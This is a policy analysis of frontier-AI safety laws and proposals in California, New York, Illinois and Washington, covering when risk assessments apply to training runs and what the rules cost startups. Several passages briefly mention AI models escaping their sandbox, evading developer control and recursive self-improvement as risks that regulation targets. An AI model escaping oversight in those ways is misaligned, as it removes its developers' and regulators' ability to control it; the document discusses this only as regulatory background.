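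A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. According to the California Legislature's analysis, these summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". Staff in the example start using the model on 1 July, so the first summary that mentions it might arrive on about 1 October, the day the model is released. If the model had been dangerous to use inside the company, the state would learn of the danger after three months of use.

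California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and the report must include a summary of the developer's risk assessment for that model. Before release, the state does not clearly require the developer to disclose anything about that model's risks.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. He can also use older laws. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta has sued OpenAI over claims that its failure to secure and monitor its models during testing led to the attack on Hugging Face. A win could push developers to take more care during testing, which SB 53 barely regulates, although the case is about a test that had already gone wrong.

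The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the text close to that of California's law, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to KPMG, the act sets heavier penalties for repeated violations, up to $3 million, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can update the law's definitions as the technology changes. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

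Illinois enacted the third law in mid-2026. A large developer there may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. A company starting its first frontier run would have to file before 1 March to avoid breaking the law on the first day of training. This is the only state duty in the table with a deadline before training, but it works like a company registration. The state publishes a list of developers that have filed, and nobody has to assess the run. KPMG gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, or about $122,000 over the four-month run.

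Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. According to CSIS, California and New York considered requiring outside review but dropped the idea. The text of the EU's AI Act doesn't require it either. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer is following its own framework, so a company whose framework allowed careless training runs could pass.

### When a developer's own promise binds it

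All three states let each developer write its own policy and then hold the developer to it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach on the grounds that companies have much of the technical expertise and officials need evidence before they can write better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also recommends starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

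SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework promises a risk assessment before every large training run, the developer has to carry one out, and California can seek a penalty if it doesn't. OpenAI, for example, could bind itself to the safety documentation it has called for by including it in its California framework.

No developer has to promise such an assessment, though, and the law gives cautious developers a reason not to, because skipping an assessment breaks the law only if the developer promised one. A developer can also withdraw the promise. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop the assessment on 1 March, start training the same day, and tell the public on 31 March. SB 1047's final text had the same weakness with stopping conditions.

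The promise still has some effect. Employees would notice if their company abandoned it, SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and a company that publishes a change can expect awkward questions. The law therefore makes it somewhat harder for a company that already assesses its training runs to stop, but does little to make other companies start.

CSIS found that, up to June 2026, the strictest state proposals had failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. That may be why none of these laws requires an assessment before training. Legislators copied developers' published policies, which mostly focus on testing existing models.

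### Voluntary testing for the federal government

The US has no equivalent federal law. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Government experts can look for abilities that matter to national security, and some have classified knowledge that company testers lack.

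CSIS reports that the order the president issued in June set up a voluntary framework, in which companies can offer the government access to their models before release. The White House had considered a stricter order after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe".

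If the developer in the example had signed such an agreement, CAISI would probably see its model between July and October. A bad test result wouldn't legally prevent release, and the developer could have been using the model internally for weeks before the tests began. The agreements may still help officials prepare for the next model by letting them learn how fast abilities are growing, but the tests come too late to affect the data or security of this training run.

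### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced two bills that would make the duties apply earlier. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would amend SB 53 to make developers assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before release. In the example, the developer would have to finish an assessment by 1 July instead of summarising one for the state around October.

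The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). For this purpose, a large developer is one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

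The bill would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, Newsweek reports. This would be the first express power in any of these states to stop a frontier training run. Bauer-Kahan's office says officials could use the orders to contain a critical safety incident or to get information about one. The power therefore looks mainly reactive. The state could halt training if the model escaped its sandbox partway through, but a worrying forecast beforehand probably wouldn't be enough to stop the run from starting.

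The evaluators may matter more for planned training runs than the assessment duty does. Frontier developers plan their next model while finishing the last one, so an evaluator examining a model before internal use could learn, for example, that its successor will have ten times the compute and much more biology data, and could ask whether the security is ready. How much this achieves depends on whether evaluators have a right to see training plans and whom they can tell. A right to see the plans would take a modest amendment and would bring AB 1 close to requiring outside review of each run before it starts.

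*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, presents his bill, SB 27, as a way to help safety keep pace with innovation. Under the bill, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the compute that goes to frontier research and development, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of new models to automate AI research.

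A compute limit could stop the run in the example without anyone assessing it. Suppose the developer has enough chips for 2 × 10^27 operations a year, and the state lets it use 40% of them for research and development. Its yearly allowance is then 8 × 10^26 operations, which is enough for the run's 3 × 10^26. If the state cut the share to 10%, the allowance would be 2 × 10^26, and the developer couldn't finish the run within the year even if the model was sure to be harmless.

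This avoids the forecasting problem, because officials need to know only how much compute the developer has and how it is being used. But the limit applies equally to dangerous and harmless runs. A limit set as a share of total compute also grows with the company. If the developer doubled its chips to serve more customers, a 10% share would allow 4 × 10^26 operations, and the run would be within the limit again. Mowshowitz reports that the bill could also lead to limits on how fast or how far abilities advance. Those limits would be more directly related to danger, but the state would have to measure ability reliably.

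Mowshowitz also mentions SB 11, which would impose a moratorium. Because the bill would forbid every covered run, no assessment would be needed.

None of these bills is likely to affect a run in March 2027. The legislature starts its main work on 4 January, and a California law passed in an ordinary session normally takes effect the following 1 January, in this case 2028. Legislators can make a bill take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation, Secure AI Project, is sponsoring both bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If he is right, the danger that the bills' supporters fear most could arrive before laws passed on the ordinary timetable take effect.

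### Proposals in Washington

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties much like those in state laws. Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish and follow a framework for assessing risks, securing model weights and deciding on releases. The very largest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to check their governance and safeguards continually.

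Continuing checks could cover a training run before the model is released, but the bill as currently outlined requires nothing for a run that is still being planned. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. If the statute's wording allowed it, the department could require every framework to include an assessment before training, without further legislation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, and its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

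In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give the government more power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would test the models.

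Their draft also includes a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty could affect decisions made before training, because choosing a model's training data is part of designing it. A developer that trained on detailed material about dangerous viruses without considering the consequences might breach the duty before anyone tested the model. In practice the government would probably discover the breach only later, and the duty's effect would depend largely on whether the government could enforce it before any harm occurred.

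Anthropic has given legislators its own draft bill. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), citing a Politico article, reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model's release or use if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the department would examine developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

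Review by a judge would give developers more protection than Anthropic had when the government ordered it to suspend Fable 5. The department might well have failed to convince a court with the published evidence about that model. But the word "imminent" makes the draft nearly useless before training. A model that doesn't exist can't pose an imminent threat to life, and even a badly secured run would threaten people only after a further event, such as a theft. For planned runs, this timing requirement is a larger restriction than the size of the harm thresholds, which critics have concentrated on.

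Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and for a government power to block risky training. Of the plans that stop short of a ban, his gives the clearest role to judging risk before training. A government can't sensibly block a run as risky without assessing it, although it could make that assessment partway through and then stop the run. Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. In the example, the new model couldn't start work on its successor until some time between 30 August and 29 September.

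The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys a covered system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. The tests would come after training. But the ban, like a firm release rule, would also discourage developers from training a model they expected it to cover.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill relies almost entirely on a ban. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. To enforce the ban before a superintelligence existed, the department would have to predict which planned training runs might produce one, which is the kind of forecast developers find hardest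 to make.

The next table sorts the main duties and powers by stage. Some of the proposals have no published text, so their entries are provisional.

| Law or proposal | The company | A planned run | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Safety framework | Notice of its size | Little, if the model never reaches the EU market | Full risk assessment and report |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Safety framework | Nothing | Summaries of risk assessments, usually every three months | Transparency report |
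| Illinois's AI Safety Act | Framework, filing, audits from 2028 | Only the company's filing | Summaries of risk assessments | Transparency report |
| AB 1 | Evaluators inside the company | Nothing until it starts, then possible suspension | Assessment beforehand | Assessment beforehand |
| SB 27 | Monthly compute reports | Possible limits on compute | Possible delay before automating AI research | Nothing new |
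| FRONTIER Act | Framework, licensed verifiers | Nothing | Whatever the framework covers | Framework covers the decision |
| Senate draft | Duty of care | Possibly design choices | Possibly the duty of care | Government can block it |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic outside evaluation | Nothing | A court can suspend it | A court can suspend it |
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside the company | Government can block risky training | Wait before building a successor | Outside testing |
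| AI Threat Prevention Act | Nothing prominent | Indirect effect of the ban | Independent tests beforehand | Independent tests beforehand |

The column for planned runs has the fewest firm duties. The proposals there also differ most in method, relying variously on notice, compute limits, bans or an official's power to refuse. None follows SB 1047's first drafts, which would have required the developer to determine what its planned model might be able to do and certify its conclusion.

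### What a federal override would remove

Several federal proposals would also override state law. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the wider package from which the FRONTIER Act came, would override for three years after enactment any state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development. Anthropic's draft would override some state requirements on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

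Supporters of one national rule have a reasonable case, because a frontier model is the same product in every state and three slightly different reporting systems add paperwork without much more safety. The national rule might also be stricter in some respects. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the Great American AI Act draft requires assessment by an independent third party, while the EU mostly relies on the manufacturer's own declaration.

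But an override of laws about *development* would most affect duties that apply early. A state could presumably still regulate how a hospital or an employer uses AI, but it would have much more trouble defending a rule about what a developer must do before a training run, or a power to suspend one. If Congress replaced such rules with a framework focused on release, no level of government would regulate the start of a training run.

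For now, state laws have influence beyond state borders. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so a California requirement could in effect cover a training run in Texas. The Trump administration has tried to weaken state laws without waiting for Congress. Its December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding, but in August 2026 KPMG considered it unclear whether the three frontier laws would be among the targets.

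If California passed AB 1 in the ordinary way in 2027 and Congress enacted the three-year override that same year, the federal law could displace the bill's requirement to assess a model ahead of internal use before any developer had to comply with it.

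## What early and late rules cost startups

America's frontier laws apply only to companies that train very large models, which most startups never do. These laws can still raise a startup's costs, because it may depend on one of those companies for its model. The amount depends on whether the startup trains large models itself, modifies a model that another company has published, or builds a product on a rented model.

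| Startup | Assessment before training | Assessment before release | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains large models | Pays for the assessment and any wait | Pays for the tests and earns nothing until they end | Pays for damages, lawyers and insurance |
| Modifies a published model | Little effect | Waits for new weights, or never gets them | Faces lawsuits over its changes, and may lose access to weights |
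| Builds on a hosted model | Slightly higher prices | Gets new models later | Faces lawsuits from customers, and developers may forbid risky uses |

An assessment before training would add little to the costs of a startup that rents its model. If the assessment costs $2 million and the model earns $1 billion, passing on the whole cost raises prices by 0.2%, or $200 a year for a startup that spends $100,000 on the model. A delay before release matters more, though most of the startup's rivals have to wait for the same model. But if the law restricts release and not internal use, a rival that made the model can use it during the delay to build a competing product.

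For a startup that modifies models, the main danger is that developers stop publishing weights. An assessment before training gives them little reason to stop, but an assessment before release may give them more if they have to answer for changes to the model that they can't foresee or undo. If they stopped, the startup would have to rent a hosted model, which it couldn't change as freely or run on its own machines.

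### Fixed costs

A startup that trains large models pays the costs of early rules directly, and a fixed cost is hardest on the smallest runs. The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume that the assessment costs $2 million for a run of any size and that training takes 100 days. The last column gives the cost of leaving the chips idle for 30 days while a regulator decides.

| Cost of the run | The assessment adds | 30 idle days add |
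|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | $3 million (30%) |
| $100 million | 2% | $30 million (30%) |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | $300 million (30%) |

If each developer expects to earn back the cost of its run plus 10%, the assessment stops every run that costs less than $20 million. The wait would stop every run, whatever its cost, but a large company can avoid much of the loss from waiting by using the chips to serve customers in the meantime. A startup that has rented chips for a single run may have no other use for them.

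The 20% burden comes from requiring as much work from a small developer as from a large one, but an assessment could cost less for a smaller run. A $10 million run will usually produce a model weaker than some already in public use, and the developer could explain this in a page, much as SB 1047's early exemption allowed.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which required evaluations, documentation and a quality management system. The estimate was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34% of the developer's investment, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, or 0.07%.

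Those percentages are low partly because the investment includes buying all the chips and servers and paying staff for a year, which comes to €234 million at 10^25 operations. A startup can rent chips instead. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive saying it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At that rate, 10^25 operations would cost around $10 million, and compliance, at nearly €1 million, would add about a tenth. The Future Society was confident that even stricter rules wouldn't hinder innovation. That is probably right for the largest developers, but the estimate leaves out the cost of delay and understates the burden on a startup that rents its chips.

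### Which companies a threshold covers

Lawmakers usually try to spare startups by setting a threshold. SB 1047 based its threshold on compute and a training cost of more than $100 million, while SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

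In this example, two hypothetical labs have no revenue yet. The lean lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million and spends $200 million a year on research and development. The rich lab trains one with 10^27 operations for $400 million and spends $1.5 billion a year.

| Trigger | Lean lab | Rich lab |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations alone | Covered | Covered |
| 10^26 operations and a $100 million training cost (SB 1047) | Exempt | Covered |
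| 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (SB 53's main duties) | Exempt | Exempt |
| $100 million a year on frontier research and development (AB 1's evaluators) | Covered | Covered |
| $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Exempt | Covered |

Revenue is a poor measure of what the rich lab can afford. A $2 million assessment would cost it about half a day's spending, yet its revenue would exempt it from SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework, leaving it with only the law's lighter duties, such as reporting incidents. A test based on spending could exempt the lean lab while still covering the rich one.

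In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to California's SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The enacted law raised the threshold to $500 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The test also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, these may include major investors, so a startup could become subject to the full set of duties by selling a large stake to a big technology company.

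### A startup about to cross the line

A startup planning a training run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations can avoid a $2 million assessment required at 10^26 by stopping just short of the threshold, with almost no loss in the model's ability. A startup planning 3 × 10^26 would have to give up two-thirds of its run, so it will probably pay. Employment law has produced similar behaviour. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many French firms just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin.

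A startup near a compute threshold may not know whether the law covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that such a threshold leaves open, such as whether to count work that the developer had to repeat after a failure. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a startup plans a run of 8 × 10^25, loses 3 × 10^25 of them in a crash and repeats that part. It has performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, though only 8 × 10^25 went into the finished model. Two states could easily count this differently. The startup has to pay a lawyer to find out whether it is covered, while a large developer far above the threshold already knows that it is.

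A company can more easily predict when it will cross a revenue or spending threshold. SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, and a company that has just passed $500 million can afford the extra work. Legislators could ease the remaining jump in requirements by giving a newly covered company a year to comply, but that would also exempt its first large training run, which may be the one that most needs checking.

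### How many models and companies

Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 contains 33 publicly disclosed models from twelve companies, each trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. Two of those companies, Mistral and Inflection AI, were young businesses with models only slightly above the threshold. Only two models had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

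Two forecasts from spring 2025 roughly agree on how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted 24 by the end of 2026, with a range of 12 to 38, and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. It expected more than 200 by 2030.

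The number of companies is much smaller than the number of models, because each company can train several. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were at the frontier. Belfield's 2024 argument that frontier training runs would soon cost more than any startup could raise was too strong. xAI launched in 2023 and within two years had trained the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations. But xAI was not a typical startup, and a company that can raise billions of dollars can pay for an assessment.

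A fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary startups as chips get cheaper. The EU already faces this problem. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations within months, and that the European Commission hadn't committed to raising it.

The EU also sets a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for its basic duties on general-purpose models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* cites a count of at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be. Developers of models above the threshold have to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*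 (2026). The work is modest, but it falls on far more small companies than any American frontier law does.

### The startup dispute over SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would crush startups, while supporters said it would hardly affect them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) said that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor, even credited the bill with "leveling the playing field for academics and startups". That claim rests largely on CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state would have begun planning under the bill. The version before the committee in June also required developers to publish uniform prices for access to covered models, which would have made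 it harder for them to favour some customers over others.

The law professor Jess Miers argued the opposite in Techdirt's *SB 1047*. Miers, a former lawyer for the industry group Chamber of Progress, wrote that nobody could know what "reasonable care" required, so developers would face endless litigation. Miers also argued that cheaper hardware would bring small developers under the bill within five to ten years, that startups that fine-tuned models would have to repeat safety assessments with every update, and that large developers might stop letting anyone modify their models.

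The complaint about uncertainty is fair, but the uncertainty mattered mainly to companies that could afford $100 million training runs. The prediction about cheaper hardware doesn't account for the cost threshold, which would have exempted cheap runs. Miers also listed BERT, a Google language model from 2018, as a covered model, but training it took only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

The claim about fine-tuning was wrong for nearly all startups too. Kohler (2024) explains in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the final bill covered fine-tuning only if it cost more than $10 million. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible for the modified model.

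But that rule also made the worry about open models reasonable. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of its model after other people had fine-tuned it. It compared a leaked estimate that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens. A startup could therefore alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as was used to train it. The original developer might be held responsible for the result, so many developers would find it safer not to publish their models.

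Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly building an AI startup, made a related argument. She feared that people would be reluctant to build on models that the developer might have to shut down. The committee had tried to address this in June by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. That would have protected startups that ran a downloaded model on their own machines, but not those that rented a hosted model.

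Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, replied that published models can create irreversible risks. If so, discouraging some publication was part of the bill's purpose, and startups would have lost access to models too dangerous to share. If the models were harmless, startups would have lost access to them with no gain in safety. The dispute over startups therefore depends partly on how dangerous people expected the models to be, which also divided them over the rest of the bill.

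### Whether large companies want the rules

Some opponents suspected that the bill favored the largest developers. In comments collected in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a group called Freedom with AI described the bill as "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their regulator's rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is common, and that companies often use regulation to keep competitors out.

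If a rule costs a large developer $20 million but keeps out a rival that would have taken $200 million of its profits, the developer gains $180 million and so has an incentive to support the rule.

Companies' positions on SB 1047 don't fit this story well. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have been the obvious winners, but Kohler records that all three opposed the bill. Anthropic gave measured support after the legislature adopted some of its amendments. Its support could reflect self-interest or a real fear of catastrophe, and probably nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more.

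Regulatory capture is a bigger risk once a law exists. When a statute requires companies to follow industry best practice, the largest companies have usually written it, and a startup may have to copy procedures designed for a staff of thousands. Under an approval rule, a regulator that has dealt with the same five companies for years will understand their applications more quickly than a newcomer's. The rules may therefore favour incumbents even if no company lobbied for that.

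### Regulating companies instead of models

A high spending threshold solves part of this problem by exempting small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favor regulating companies rather than models for reasons that have little to do with startups. The group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their training methods, so legislators would need to update the trigger less often. A law that regulates the company can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as weak protection for a secret training method or many small models working together. Officials also wouldn't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

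They expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but think courts could deal with this, as they do in banking and labour law. The split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models from companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that for those models "we do not have any very good answer". Small specialised biology models, for example, would fall below a spending threshold as easily as a compute threshold.

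A law aimed at companies could still require an assessment before each large training run. The spending threshold would determine only which companies had to do these assessments.

### Evidence from privacy law

The best-studied case of regulation and technology startups is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares American investors' deals in the EU with deals in the United States from 2014 to 2019. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that after the law took effect, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. The declines were largest for new ventures and those that relied on data,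 but they eased over time.

The same study found no significant fall in investment by Europeans. Three of its four economists had found such a fall in an earlier study, described in INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. The earlier study compared EU ventures with those in the United States and elsewhere. Their summary for Competition Policy International reports that, relative to American firms, EU firms got 22% fewer deals from foreign investors and 12% fewer from investors in their own country. The fall in foreign investment is therefore the more reliable finding.

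GDPR's effect on products may have been larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps. The missing new apps are probably the greater loss, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed.

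Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors, and the market had become 17% more concentrated, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of the year.

These numbers would greatly overstate the effect of a rule on frontier training runs. GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including a two-person app company, whereas SB 53 exempts nearly every startup. With AI law too, though, investors would probably dislike uncertain rules, especially in a country they know less well, and newer companies would probably suffer more. If ordinary startups began to cross a law's compute threshold, its effects would be closer to those of GDPR.

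### Evidence from medical devices

An approval rule for AI would be more like medical device approval. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern compared the first company to seek American approval for a new type of high-risk device with the companies that followed. The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer. Stern estimated that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they were less able to afford the wait.

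Technical novelty explained little of the difference. Approval became faster after the regulator published objective guidelines for a type of device, so the regulator's uncertainty about what to ask for seems to have delayed the pioneers. An AI regulator would start with few settled tests, and the first startup to try a new training method could face a similar delay. Publishing the standards early would especially help startups, since they can't keep paying staff through months of questions.

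### Cost estimates for products that use AI

Startups that build products have more to fear from the part of the EU's AI Act that regulates "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams. The Center for Data Innovation estimated in 2021 that the proposed law would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years, and that a small business with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the Center's estimate misused CEPS research. The Center had apparently applied a compliance cost of 17% to all spending on AI, although CEPS expected only about a tenth of AI systems to be high-risk. Counting only those systems would bring the total nearer €3 billion, and it would be lower still because many companies already do some of what the law requires.

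The cost to a single startup is still serious. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. For a startup with €2 million in the bank, setup would take roughly 10 to 17% of that. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece, gives a higher range of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers.

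The EU has since postponed most of these rules until December 2027 or August 2028. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a proposal to let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system. The estimates are of little use for judging the cost of assessing training runs, but they show how much regulating uses of AI raises startups' costs. Such regulation can take a large part of a product startup's savings, whereas a requirement on a few developers raises the prices the startup pays by a fraction of a percent.

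### What reactive rules cost startups

Liability after harm also imposes fixed costs on startups. If defending a lawsuit costs $3 million, that is 0.03% of a year's revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 60% for one earning $5 million. In the United States, the startup usually can't recover its legal fees even if it wins. It might buy insurance, but the insurer will charge for the time it takes to understand an unfamiliar product. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance before training could do more to keep small developers out than an assessment would.

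Lawsuits can also hurt startups by driving away their suppliers. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants that contained Teflon made by DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material per implant. DuPont mostly won, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of implants then fell sharply relative to patenting of other medical technologies.

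If victims of a startup's medical chatbot could collect damages from the company that made the underlying model, that company might refuse to serve medical startups at all. Suppliers of implant materials responded to lawsuits in the same way, and Congress gave them legal protection in 1998. Protecting AI developers too would help startups get models, but it would also give developers less reason to make those models safe.

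Rules can also arrive without warning. When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, businesses that had built on it lost the model for 19 days. A startup that earned $10,000 a day from such a product and had no substitute would have lost $190,000, or 950 times the $200 it might pay per year for a pre-training assessment. It could protect itself by making its product work with a second developer's model, which takes engineers' time but is probably worth it.

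Early rules can reduce this risk if they give officials a clear standard and a less drastic option than a shutdown. They don't remove it, since Fable 5 had gone through extensive testing before its release.

A startup benefits from predictable costs, even when they are no lower on average. A certain cost of $2 million and a 5% chance of losing $40 million are equally expensive on average. A large company could treat them alike, but a startup with $20 million in the bank would survive the first and go bankrupt if the $40 million loss occurred. It can also include a known cost when it asks investors for money. A startup that trains large models may therefore prefer a modest assessment to the risk of a lawsuit, provided it doesn't face both. SB 1047 would have required the assessment without giving compliant developers any protection from lawsuits.
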